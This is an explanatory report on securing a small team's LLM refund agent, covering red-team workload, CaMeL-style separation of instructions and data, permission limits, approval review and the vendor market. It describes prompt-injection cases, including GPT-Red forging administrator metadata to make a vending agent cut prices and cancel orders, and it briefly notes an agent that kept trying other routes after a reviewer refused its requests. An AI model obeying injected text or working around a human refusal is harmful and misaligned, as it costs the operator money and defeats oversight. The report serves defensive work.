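People who build a system tend to overlook the same things when they test it as when they designed it. If everyone assumed that customers couldn't write to the order record, nobody will think of attacking through the delivery note. Independent testers also differ widely in what they find. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025), ten professionals each attacked a university network of 8,000 machines for up to ten hours. Together they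 found 49 valid flaws, but nobody found more than 13. Most participants found the same two flaws, while most of the others were found by only one or two people. A network that size has far more to find than one refund agent, but the result suggests that two colleagues will miss a lot.

The example team can change one member of the pair each time and invite someone from customer support for an hour. Support staff know how customers argue for refunds. One tester interviewed for *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) described a company that places selected users among its professional red-teamers as potential attackers.

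Skills also fade in the six months between exercises. The monthly work on new techniques keeps one engineer in practice, but the second person may have forgotten how to read the tool logs. That person can warm up by repeating two attacks from the previous exercise, which also tests whether the old fixes still work.

The most common failure is probably that teams put product work ahead of fixing what they find. Ren and colleagues found that red-teaming often took place just before release, when its results could no longer easily influence the design. One outside tester said that a company's leadership halted the attacks because it wanted the defenders to win. In *The LLM Security Blind Spot*, Gunter Ollmann, chief technology officer of Cobalt, says nearly 80% of critical AI risks go ignored. Cobalt sells penetration tests (authorised attacks on a customer's systems), so the figure is weak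 evidence about companies in general.

The example team should hold the exercise at least a month before a major release and reserve the last half-day for fixes. Any finding that produces a forbidden refund falls under the release rule described earlier, so it can't wait. Every other finding needs an owner and a date.

### Evidence on small teams

We lack good evidence on how small teams test LLM products. Surveys that break down results by company size cover security in general, while studies of AI red-teaming mostly cover large companies or researchers.

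The best figures by company size come from the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which the research company Ipsos carried out between August and December 2025. A company of only the six engineers would count as a micro business. Among micro businesses, 44% had an external cyber security provider, up from 39% a year earlier. Only 21% had a formal incident response plan, compared with 76% of large businesses. Among small businesses, the next size up, 41% had assessed their cyber security risks, down from 48%.

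Among businesses using, adopting or considering AI, 24% had practices to manage its security risks. That figure covers businesses of all sizes, including those that only use a chatbot, so it doesn't show how many small developers red-team their own products.

Companies that sell security services have surveyed AI testing more directly. HackerOne's *Some CISOs Feel Prepared for AI, Some Don't* reports on 303 security leaders at large organisations in early 2026. Almost all ran more AI systems than a year before, but fewer formally tested most of them. Lakera's *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* discloses that its survey results are unweighted and have larger margins of error for subgroups, so a breakdown by company size would be especially unreliable. Both companies benefit if readers conclude that they need more testing.

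Interviews by Ren and colleagues at Syracuse University give a better idea of daily practice. They spoke to 17 people in China, more than half of whom had less than a year's experience of red-teaming. Three were engineers who doubled as red-teamers, as the example team's would. Most participants who gave a team size worked in groups of six to ten. The smallest group had four members, which would still be two thirds of the example team's engineers. Of the 15 red-teamers asked about automated tools, 11 had hoped for a lot from them but didn't rely on them.

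A second interview study, *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), had 22 participants, including students and a postdoctoral researcher. The interviewers based their questions on datasets and articles the participants had published. Small product teams rarely publish either, so this approach would tend to miss them.

### Whether AI agents can do part of the work

In a 2026 SANS Institute survey of 536 practitioners, 61% used AI in red-teaming, according to *SEC536*, the page for a course SANS sells. That figure doesn't show how much human work the AI replaced.

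Yang and colleagues, at Johns Hopkins University, tested whether AI agents could find business-rule flaws like the one in Graylog. Amazon partly funded the research. The researchers took 132 real flaws, disguised the names of the programs and gave each of six agents 20 minutes and $5 per attempt. The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.8, found the flaw in 23.11% of attempts. All the agents together missed 69 of the 132 flaws, despite making 12 attempts at each. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success at that rate, ten attempts would find a given flaw 93% of the time.

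Agents most often failed because they didn't work out the business rule, which happened in about 35% of unsuccessful attempts. A team can write down the rules for its agent, which might help considerably, but the researchers didn't test this. Access to the source code raised the success rate across all six agents from 11.11% to 18.06%. On a set of 20 flaws, restoring the programs' real names raised the success rate from 21.25% to 40.83%, partly because agents drew on what they already knew about the software. The example team's code has no public history to recall, so 21.25% is the better guide.

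These results may understate what the newest models can do. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 4 of 20 longer attempts to find flaws chosen because earlier agents had missed them. The researchers also counted only the flaw they were looking for, not any others an agent found. But OpenAI's safeguards blocked all 20 attempts with GPT-6 Astra, so a team may not be able to use the strongest model for this work.

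Agents do better at searching large networks. In the university test by Lin and colleagues, an agent called ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, and 82% of its 11 reports were valid. That version cost $59 an hour, about the same as the researchers' figure of $60 for a professional. A version costing $18 an hour came seventh, and only 55% of its reports were valid. Both versions missed a serious flaw that 80% of the professionals found, because exploiting it required using a graphical interface. The study is from 2025, uses older models and has too few participants for firm conclusions. OpenAI helped fund it, and several of its researchers work at Gray Swan.

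The closest test to a refund agent is in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which set OpenAI's attacking model, GPT-Red, against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then sent the real agent a message with false metadata that made it look like it came from an administrator. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 to sell at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. People had chosen all three goals and supplied the description and the simulation. GPT-Red also did better than human attackers in the comparison described earlier, but Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find scenarios or types of attack that it misses.

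*AutoPI* (2026) recommends judging automated attackers on variety as well as success rate, as the team already does with its own test suite. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) warns that agents chosen for their results on single-goal tests may "fail silently on realistic targets".

For now, the example team should use an AI agent as a third attacker. The pair can give it the source code and the page of rules, run it on the isolated test copy overnight after the second day, and read its reports in the morning. It will try more variations than two people can, but somebody has to check every report, because the agents in both academic studies reported ordinary server responses as successful attacks. The refund log makes checking easier for the chosen harm. The team shouldn't reduce the 96 hours until it has compared the agent's findings with its own over at least two exercises.

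### The year's total

The four kinds of work add up as follows:

187 (notices and patches) + 46 (upkeep of the checks) + 120 (new techniques and model changes) + 96 (exercises) = 449 hours

The team has 368 hours, so it is 81 hours short, or 22% of its budget, before any incident. The result depends on the team's assumptions, and some matter more than others:

| Change | Hours needed | Hours available | Difference |
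|---|---|---|---|
| None | 449 | 368 | 81 short |
| The engineer dismisses ten of the fifteen weekly notices in two minutes each | 388 | 368 | 20 short |
| One new technique a month instead of two | 401 | 368 | 33 short |
| One exercise a year instead of two | 401 | 368 | 33 short |
| Thirty relevant notices a week instead of fifteen | 564 | 368 | 196 short |
| Ten security hours a week instead of eight | 449 | 460 | 11 spare |

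The number of notices and the weekly hours have the largest effect. The team can measure the number of notices within a month, and its managers decide the weekly hours. No single cut to the work in the table closes the gap, but dismissing notices quickly and running one exercise a year would together reduce the total to 340 hours.

The total also leaves out tasks such as building the test suite in the first year, handling notices while the engineer is on holiday, and making repairs too large to finish in the last half-day of an exercise. An incident that occupied two engineers for a 40-hour week would take 80 hours and almost double the shortfall.

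The 81-hour shortfall is small compared with the company's total engineering time. Shared among six engineers, it is 13.5 hours each a year, or about 0.7% of their working time. The exercises already require 48 hours from the second member of the pair, who has no security time in the budget. If the managers grant those hours separately, the shortfall drops to 33 hours.

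## Limiting the damage from attacks the tests miss

The example team can test only a small share of the techniques attackers might use, and filters often fail against attackers who adapt. The team can also assume that some injections will succeed and design the product so that a hijacked agent can do little harm. For example, a limit on refunds works equally well against known and unpublished techniques.

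### Fewer tools and narrower permissions

A hijacked agent can only use the tools it has. If the refund agent has a web browser left over from a prototype, removing it doesn't affect customers and takes away one way for an attacker to send data out.

The team can then narrow what each remaining tool may do. The lookup function can return only the orders of the customer who sent the message, and the reply function can write only to that customer. The surrounding code, rather than the model's instructions, has to enforce these limits. It should also identify the customer from a login or a personal link, since attackers can forge a sender's address.

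Overly narrow permissions stop an agent from doing its job. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested defences on 60 open-ended tasks, such as online shopping, where the agent discovers some of the steps along the way. GPT-4o completed 53% of them with no defence. A defence that selects the tools at the start cut this to 8%, often because it had removed a tool the agent needed later. Another defence, Progent, which adjusts permissions during the task, cut the attack success rate from 38% to 2%, but the agent completed only 7% of the tasks.

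Both defences had to choose permissions automatically from sets of 27 to 39 tools. The example team has three tools and one kind of task, so an engineer can write the permissions by hand, and the team should lose much less.

### Isolation and reversal

When an agent writes and runs code, a sandbox can confine that code to an environment with no access to other files or the network. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing also cut the permission prompts people had to answer in its coding agent, Claude Code, by 84%.

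The refund agent doesn't need to run generated code, so the team should leave that ability out. The library that opens attachments still handles files from strangers, so it should run in a sandbox without network access.

Logs that link each refund to the email that preceded it help the team reverse an attack, but they can't bring back money that has left the account. If the team holds refunds for 24 hours before paying them, someone can cancel any that came from a hijacked session, though honest customers also wait a day longer.

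*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests sorting actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. The product blocks dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. The refund agent could look up the customer's own order automatically, but it would need a person's approval for a large refund and could never change where a refund goes.

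### The refund agent before and after

Suppose the company has 400 orders recent enough for a refund, each worth $120, and the payment provider rejects refunds above the original price. If the agent may refund any sum on any order, one hijacked session could cost the company $48,000 (400 × $120). The attacker might receive little of it, since refunds go back to the cards used for the orders, but the company would still lose the money.

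Now suppose that refunds above $50 need a person's approval. The greatest loss depends on how the team writes the rule:

| Rule in the refund function | Greatest loss from one session without approval |
|---|---|
| Any sum on any order | $48,000 |
| Approval for any single refund above $50 | $48,000 |
| Approval once an order's refunds exceed $50 in total | $20,000 |
| The same total, and only for one order of the customer who wrote | $50 |

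The partial-refund trick described earlier gets around a limit on single refunds. Limiting the total refunded per order stops the trick, but the agent can still refund $50 on all 400 orders. The loss falls to $50 only if the session is also restricted to one order.

An attacker with several orders can open several sessions, so the team also needs a daily cap on the total refunded without approval. With a cap of $500 that resets at midnight, an attack from Friday evening to Monday morning could take $2,000 across four calendar days. On a busy day, the cap would make some honest customers wait for a person to approve their refunds. An attacker could also use up the cap to delay everyone else's refunds.

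Approvals take time too. If 20 refunds a week exceed the limit and each takes three minutes to check, that is 52 hours a year. Support staff can do this work, but if the engineers have to do it, they have less time for other security work.

### Whether people read what they approve

People who see many approval requests may stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran a coding study with 1,053 paid testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

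Anthropic published the study to justify replacing those prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had less to lose than they would in their own projects. Still, problems with user review also appear in reports from ordinary use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that such problems contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

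If the team's reviewer caught only 13.6% of false refund requests, approval would add little protection. A hijacked session could take $50 without approval and then request the other $70, for an average loss of about $110 (50 + 0.864 × 70). That is nearly the full $120 price of the order but still far below $48,000. The rule that ties each session to one order works even if the reviewer approves everything, so the team should build the limits in code first and use approval as an extra check.

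Reviewers will probably do better with requests that are rare and easy to judge. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its individual actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) warns that reviewers may need information from outside an action to judge it. The approval page should therefore show the price, delivery date and earlier refunds from the order record beside the customer's email. It shouldn't rely on the agent's summary, which an attacker may have influenced.

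*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that approval prompts should also show whether an action can be undone. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent kept trying other ways. Once a reviewer refuses a refund, the agent should therefore be blocked from acting on that case again. The team can check whether reviewers catch false requests by inserting one a month, with the payment disabled.

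### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

Approval comes after the agent has chosen an action. A more thorough design prevents untrusted text from determining which actions the agent chooses. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents the best-known version, CaMeL, which builds on developer Simon Willison's earlier proposal to split the work between two LLMs.

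Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with an assistant that has to find Bob's address in the user's last email and remind him of tomorrow's meeting:

1. A privileged LLM reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the email and stores it where the privileged LLM can't see it.
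3. A quarantined LLM, which has no tools, reads the email and returns something in the format of an email address.
4. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted because it came from the email.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy. It sends the message if the address is already known and trusted, and otherwise asks the user.

If the email contains hidden text telling the assistant to forward the whole inbox, the attack fails because the assistant fixed its plan before reading the email, and the plan has no such step. But hidden text could still make the quarantined LLM return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The program would then follow the plan but write to the wrong person, which CaMeL's labels are meant to catch.

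A label records where a value came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the general rules for such labels. If the program computes *z* from *x* and *y*, then *z* takes on the restrictions of both:

- *z* is trusted only if *x* and *y* are both trusted
- readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

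If Alice and Bob may read a file, and Bob and Carol may read an email, only Bob may read a summary of both. The interpreter then applies policies to each tool call. One policy allows an action with serious consequences only if trusted data led to it. Another allows data to be sent only if every recipient may read it.

The refund agent differs from Willison's example because the person making the request also writes the text the team can't trust. An engineer can solve this by writing one program for all customers. The program looks up the logged-in customer's order, has a quarantined LLM sort the complaint into one of a few categories, checks the refund policy in ordinary code, and issues the refund or passes the case to a person.

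An injection can't add a step to this program, but it can make the LLM pick the wrong category. A customer can get the same result by lying about a damaged parcel, so the refund limits are still necessary.

### What CaMeL's tests show

The first version of the CaMeL paper reported that the system completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025). *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes the two successful injections recorded in the CaMeL paper's evaluation. In one, the user had told the agent to pay whatever a document said, and the attacker had changed the document. In the other, the benchmark counted a word-for-word quotation of a hotel review as an attack.

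Later tests by researchers offering alternatives to CaMeL also found strong security but lower completion rates. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL, which stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. Garby and colleagues ran the banking tasks with CaMeL's policies on. CaMeL blocked every attack but completed 18 of 48 attempts, about half as many as with the policies off.

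In the tests for *MetaPermit* (2026), CaMeL often retrieved the information and then stopped before finishing the user's task, even though the attack had failed.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in the labels. CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program changes the variable. If a program changes a public variable only when the account balance is low, an unchanged variable reveals that the balance is high, even though the variable is still labeled public.

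The protection can also fail when several agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested groups in which each agent had its own copy of CaMeL. One agent passed on text from a poisoned database, and the next treated it as a request from its user. Sending instructions and data between agents separately fixed this. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate copies and 0.0% with the fix. The attacks were set in advance, so an attacker who adapts to the defense might still succeed.

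The same study suggests that CaMeL reduces usefulness less with better models. On a set of multi-step professional tasks, individual copies of CaMeL cut the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Ilia Shumailov worked on both this study and the original CaMeL paper.

### Which products can't work this way

CaMeL suits tasks whose steps follow from the user's request, but not tasks where untrusted text has to influence what the agent does next. Examples include an assistant told to do whatever an email asks, a coding agent that follows instructions in a bug report, and a research agent that chooses its next search based on the page it just read.

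By Li and colleagues' count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan, which helps explain CaMeL's better results there. All 60 of their own tasks require this, and CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four models in their main comparison. Those models are now old, and a newer one could prepare for more possibilities in advance, but it still couldn't plan for a step that nobody could foresee.

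*AutoDojo* finds that injections succeed much more often when the user lets the content determine which action to take. Products that can't separate instructions from data are therefore often the most exposed to attack.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen can use part of the design. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote out many possible branches in advance. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker couldn't add new instructions but could still steer the agent into a harmful branch, for example with a fake cookie notice that led to a malicious website.

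Another compromise is to ask a person to vouch for the data. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, a harmless email contains a to-do list with ten items. The user confirms once that the email is trustworthy, and the agent carries out all ten without asking again. On AgentDojo, their agent needed up to 1.9 times fewer human interventions than an earlier design. But a user who wrongly vouches for a poisoned email lets through everything in it.

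The example team can use the fixed program for refunds and send unusual emails to a person. It doesn't need to install CaMeL or have an LLM write a new plan for each email. Customers with unusual problems will wait longer, and the engineers will have to change the program whenever the refund policy changes.

### The effect on the workload

Removing what the product doesn't need also reduces the number of security notices. Typical candidates are optional framework packages, connectors to services the company no longer uses, and programs in the operating-system image that the product never runs. If this halves the fifteen weekly notices, the team saves 57.5 hours a year:

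7.5 × 10 × 46 ÷ 60 = 57.5

The shortfall drops from 81 hours to 23.5. Before removing anything, the team can check whether halving is realistic by counting how many of last month's notices concerned components on the removal list. If removing the components and retesting takes two eight-hour days, the team saves 41.5 hours in the first year.

This saving overlaps with the saving from dismissing ten of the fifteen notices in two minutes each, because notices about unused components are often the easiest to dismiss. If all the notices that disappear are among those ten, the two measures together save about 73 hours, which still leaves the team about 8 hours short.

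The calculation keeps urgent patches at two a month because unused components are less likely to be exposed to outsiders, so removing them may prevent few emergencies. The refund limits make an attack the tests miss much less expensive, though they don't shorten the list of techniques to test.

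## What vendors sell and what it costs

If the example team halves its notices, it will still be 23.5 hours short each year and could pay a vendor to do some of the remaining work. Security vendors sell five kinds of service for LLM products: expert assessments, testing platforms, filters, managed monitoring and patching, and bounties or contests. Buying a filter won't free up hours for a team that lacks time to test.

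### Five services and the work they leave

An expert assessment replaces one of the team's own red-team exercises. Consultants attack the product for several days and write a report. TrustedSec's *Large Language Model (LLM) Assessment* describes a mainly manual test that leads to strategic recommendations, and Razorthorn's *AI Red Teaming* describes attack scenarios tailored to the customer's system. According to *AI Security Testing*, Kroll tests an LLM only as part of a penetration test of the whole web application, so it also looks for flaws in the ordinary code.

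The team still has to define the scope, provide a test copy, explain the refund policy and fix what the consultants find. If the model changes every four months, findings about its behaviour apply to the current model for at most that long. Findings about the code stay valid until that code changes.

A continuous testing platform takes over part of the monthly work on new attacks. The vendor maintains the attacks and the judge. The customer connects its product, and an engineer still has to add tests for the product's own rules, read the findings and fix the problems. ASAPP, which sells AI for customer service, built its testing on Promptfoo. It screens for more than 50 types of vulnerability and tracks the attack success rate for each model update, according to Help Net Security's *ASAPP expands adversarial testing for enterprise AI systems*. Each run updates the results, but the attacks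 become outdated unless the vendor keeps adding techniques.

A team that buys a runtime filter still needs to do all its testing. Help Net Security's *Anaconda combines agent swarms with autonomous security testing* (2026) reports that filters from the software company Anaconda can approve, modify or block an agent's risky behaviour. The team has to set the policies, release legitimate emails that the filter stops, and repeat its tests with the filter on. Adaptive attacks got past most of the filters described earlier, so the buyer also depends on how quickly the vendor responds to new techniques.

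Managed patching replaces some of the work of fixing software flaws. Anaconda's service has three steps, set out in Help Net Security's *Anaconda Vulnerability Remediation tests Python security fixes in customer environments* (2026):

1. The customer submits a list of flaws, along with its package versions and build settings.
2. Anaconda's staff and AI agents decide whether a simple upgrade is safe enough. If it isn't, they adapt an existing fix to the customer's version or write a new one, then test the result against the customer's environment.
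3. The customer receives the fix with a record of the changes and tests, and deploys it.

The customer supplies the list, so the example team would still spend 115 hours reading notices if it bought this service. A package will need another fix if somebody finds another flaw in it.

With managed monitoring, a vendor's staff watch the product's logs and alerts, including at weekends. They might notice 50 refunds in ten minutes, but someone on the development team still has to decide whether those refunds are genuine. The alerts need revising whenever the agent gets a new tool.

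A bounty pays outsiders for each valid weakness they report, and a public contest offers prizes for a limited time. Either can bring in many people with a wider range of ideas than two colleagues would have. The team has to write the rules, provide a safe copy to attack and check every report, including duplicates and mistakes. Checking fifty reports at 15 minutes each would take 12.5 hours. Contest results go out of date, just as those of an expert assessment do. A bounty can stay open and keep producing new findings, but one with small rewards for a little-known refund agent may attract few skilled attackers.

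### Published prices

Most platform vendors give a price only on request. Of the six commercial platforms that Agent Security Index compared in November 2026, only Enkrypt AI published its prices. Enkrypt AI's *Secure your Agents in Production* lists three plans with fixed prices, each of which includes filters as well as testing:

| Plan | Yearly cost, billed monthly | Yearly cost, billed annually | Starting credits | New credits each month |
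|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | $0 | $0 | 500 | 50 |
| Launch | $1,788 ($149 a month) | $1,608 | 5,000 | 250 |
| Scale | $17,988 ($1,499 a month) | $16,188 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The credits matter more than the monthly fee. A full red-team assessment uses 5,000 credits. A Launch customer can run one with the starting credits but can't save up enough monthly credits for another, because unused credits roll over only up to twice the monthly allocation, or 500 on Launch. A second assessment requires buying extra credits at the plan's rate, which the pricing page doesn't give. If that rate were the monthly fee divided by the monthly credits, another full assessment on Launch would cost $2,980 (5,000 × $149 ÷ 250). The fee also pays for other features, so the real rate may be lower. Before subscribing, a team should ask what the rate is and whether the rollover limit applies to unused starting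 credits.

The cheaper paid plan also doesn't automatically block releases in the build pipeline. That feature comes with Scale, which costs ten times as much, although a team can set up its own release rule with a free scanner. Large customers negotiate an enterprise contract, which Amazon's AWS marketplace lists as a base fee plus charges for extra use.

Prices for expert assessments are easier to find in the UK, where public bodies buy through a government marketplace that publishes suppliers' rates. One supplier's rate card, *G Cloud 14* (2026), lists AI penetration testing at £1,600 per eight-hour day, a third more than its £1,200 rate for ordinary penetration testing. At the AI rate, two consultants would cost £9,600 for three days, and two such assessments a year would cost £19,200. Bulletproof's *Red Teaming G-Cloud Price List* (2024) gives a standard rate of £1,400 a day for conventional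 red-teaming.

An actual purchase is better evidence of cost than a price list. Find a Tender, the UK government's procurement site, lists a £150,000 contract in which the country's AI Safety Institute sought penetration tests of up to 20 applications a year. If the contract lasted one year and the institute used all 20 tests, each cost £7,500. That would buy just under six days at the rate card's £1,300 a day for tests to the same government standard. The price per test would be lower if the contract ran longer and higher if the institute used fewer tests.

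American vendors publish wider ranges. Synack's *How Much Does a Pentest Cost?* puts the cheapest penetration tests at $5,000 and the average at $18,300. TrustedSec gives $40,000 to $80,000 for a red-team assessment of a company with 100 to 1,000 employees. Both companies sell these tests, and none of these figures is specific to LLM products. Assessing one refund agent should cost much less than testing an entire company, so £9,600 is a reasonable first estimate for the example team.

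### The case for buying

Vendors can spread the cost of following new attacks over many customers. The example team spends about an hour and a half finding each new technique and writing the first versions of the attack, or 36 hours a year for two techniques a month. A hundred similar teams would spend 3,600 hours, roughly the working year of two specialists, with much of the work duplicated. If they all paid one vendor, two specialists could study far more than 24 techniques a year. Each team would still need to adapt the attacks to its own product.

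A vendor can also employ specialists whom a small company couldn't keep busy. The team's two exercises take 96 hours a year, about 5% of a full-time specialist's 1,840 working hours. A consultant who attacks a different product every week stays in practice and recognises mistakes they have seen other customers make.

Vendors may also see attacks before their customers do. Gray Swan, whose tests of model resistance appeared earlier, runs Arena, a public platform where people compete to make AI systems break their rules. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the latest Arena contest offered $300,000 for indirect prompt injections. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the prizes, and Gray Swan released new scenarios every week.

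Gray Swan uses the attacks from its Arena contestants to train two products, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, an article published in translation. Shade is an agent that continuously attacks a customer's product, and Cygnal filters the model's inputs, outputs and tool use. One contestant, a security engineer at a games company, entered more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year and earned $10,000, or less than $10 a challenge. A small team would struggle to buy human attacks at that price, because it lacks the platform and a community of about 15,000 people.

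Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people now have both the skill and the willingness to attack leading models, because testing agents takes more technical preparation than testing chatbots. His explanation is plausible, though he has a commercial interest in it because his company sells access to such people. A shortage would strengthen the case for sharing specialists, but it could also raise their fees.

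The example team might benefit from the contest without becoming a customer. If the sponsors train their models on the successful attacks, everyone who uses the later models gains some protection. Shade and Cygnal would add to that protection only if the attacks they learned from resemble those that a refund agent faces. AI laboratories provide most of Gray Swan's revenue, according to Forbes, and its other customers include 20 large businesses. Its methods may therefore suit a small support product less well.

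### The case against buying

Tests that a vendor sells to every customer tend to miss rules that apply to only one product. The repeated partial refunds described earlier, for example, would pass any test that doesn't check for the refund policy. The team has to supply that policy, either by giving a consultant its page of rules or by having an engineer add a custom test to a platform.

The size of a vendor's attack collection is a poor measure of how thorough its platform is. Zscaler (2025) credits SPLX, a testing company it bought, with more than 5,000 attack simulations. CrowdStrike (2026) reports more than 100 attack strategies for Dreadnode, and Anaconda advertises more than 300 attack categories. Simulations, strategies and categories are different units, so these numbers can't be compared directly. Thousands of prompts can also repeat a few techniques, as the research on attack variety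 showed.

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains what happens when buyers can't judge quality, using the example of used cars. The same reasoning can apply to security assessments. Suppose a careful assessment is worth £12,000 to the buyer and costs the consultant £10,000 to deliver, while a superficial one is worth £4,000 and costs £3,000. If half the consultants are careful and buyers can't tell which, buyers will pay at most the average value of £8,000. Careful consultants can't cover their costs at that price, so they leave the market. Buyers then find only superficial assessments and pay at most £4,000, although both sides would have gained from a careful one.

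The security researcher Ross Anderson applied Akerlof's argument to computer security in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001). Buyers who can't measure how secure a product is won't pay extra for security, which gives vendors little reason to invest in it. Anderson also warned that a company paying for an evaluation of its own product has an incentive to choose a lenient evaluator. A small team that mainly wants a report to show its customers could face the same temptation.

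The market for LLM testing only partly fits Akerlof's model. Consultants have reputations to protect, customers can buy again or go elsewhere, and a team can check a reported weakness by repeating the attack. But it's harder for the team to see what the consultant missed. A report with no serious findings could come from a safe product or a careless test, and the buyer couldn't tell which.

Vendors' statistics don't help much either. Anaconda (2026) announced in August that Enkrypt AI had found vulnerabilities in 73% of about 25,000 MCP servers, programs that connect agents to tools through a common standard. In December the company reported 48% for more than 64,000 servers, according to Help Net Security. The servers may have become safer, or the sample or the test may have changed. A customer can't tell from the percentages how accurate the scanner is.

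Finding more weaknesses also creates more work. If an assessment produces 20 valid findings and each takes three hours to fix and test, the repairs take 60 hours. The example team might save time by having consultants run the attack, but then have no time to make the repairs. It can ask the consultants to concentrate on refunds and customer data, and to rank their findings by cost to the company.

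### Four acquisitions in twelve months

Larger companies bought or agreed to buy four LLM testing companies between November 2025 and November 2026. Three of the four, SPLX, Enkrypt AI and Dreadnode, were among the six commercial platforms in Agent Security Index's comparison.

On 3 November 2025, the cloud security company Zscaler announced its purchase of SPLX and said it would integrate SPLX's technology into its main security platform. SPLX didn't explain how the company itself would fit into Zscaler, but Techzine expected a full merger (*Zscaler protects the entire AI lifecycle after acquiring SPLX*).

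On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo. It planned to build Promptfoo's testing tools into Frontier, its platform for company agents, and to continue the open-source project. OpenAI didn't disclose the price. Promptfoo was reportedly valued at $86 million after a funding round in July 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*.

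Anaconda announced on 4 August 2026 that it had acquired Enkrypt AI, with "no changes to existing products, plans, or support for current users". Two months later, Anaconda presented attack testing and filters as part of its own platform. Enkrypt AI's separate plans were still on sale in November.

CrowdStrike signed an agreement to buy Dreadnode on 3 November 2026 and expected to complete the purchase in its fiscal fourth quarter, which ends in January 2027. It plans to offer Dreadnode's testing through Falcon, its main security product. Asianet Newsable's *CrowdStrike To Reportedly Buy AI Security Startups For $495M* reports that the Wall Street Journal put the price at about $95 million and that CrowdStrike hasn't confirmed the figure.

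For a small team, the main price risk is bundling. A company that sells to large organisations may keep a testing tool's price low but offer it only as part of a larger platform that six engineers don't need. None of the four announcements mentions a price rise, and Anaconda's promise to current users has no stated end date.

A vendor's service may also change after an acquisition. Zscaler told investors that the outcome of its SPLX acquisition could depend on keeping SPLX's employees and on how the deal affected SPLX's existing business. Such warnings are routine and aren't evidence of trouble. But the researchers who write new attacks are much of what a customer pays for, and an acquisition can change what they work on. CrowdStrike plans to move Dreadnode's team into its research laboratory. A larger owner could also give researchers more money, data and computing power.

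OpenAI now owns Promptfoo, which customers may use to compare OpenAI's models with those of its competitors. This could make the tool less independent, but its open-source licence limits the risk because anyone can inspect the tests, change them or maintain an independent version.

CrowdStrike plans to turn Dreadnode's findings into policy recommendations for Falcon Guardian, its protection for running agents. This could block weaknesses sooner, but it also creates a different conflict of interest, because CrowdStrike has a reason to recommend its own filter even when narrowing an agent's permissions would be cheaper and safer. Gray Swan and Anaconda also sell both tests and filters, so buyers will often face this conflict.

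### Free alternatives

The model provider Anthropic trains its models to resist attacks. It has also begun a public beta of a monitoring service for eligible organisations, described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). The service looks for harmful patterns across several conversations, because each message in an attack may look harmless on its own. The conversations stay in the customer's cloud storage, and the customer pays for storage and usage.

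When the system detects a possible threat, it sends the customer a case file without the prompts or replies. Someone on the customer's staff then has to find the conversation and investigate. The system could detect an agent breaking into an internal database, but it may miss a refund that violates the customer's own policy.

Open-source tools are free to download but take a good deal of time to use. Besides the three scanners described earlier, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard checks running AI services against more than 1,600 CVEs. It also uses a language model to look for malicious "skills", files of instructions that extend an agent. Help Net Security's *AI-Infra-Guard* (2026) reports that the tool wrongly flagged between 1.2% and 18.67% of harmless skills in its developers' tests, depending on the model that judged them. At those rates, a team with 100 harmless skills would have between about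 one and 19 false alarms to review.

The tool also has no login, and it stores the access keys for every model it tests. Its developers recommend putting it behind a firewall and a password-protected proxy. A paid platform would normally handle that setup.

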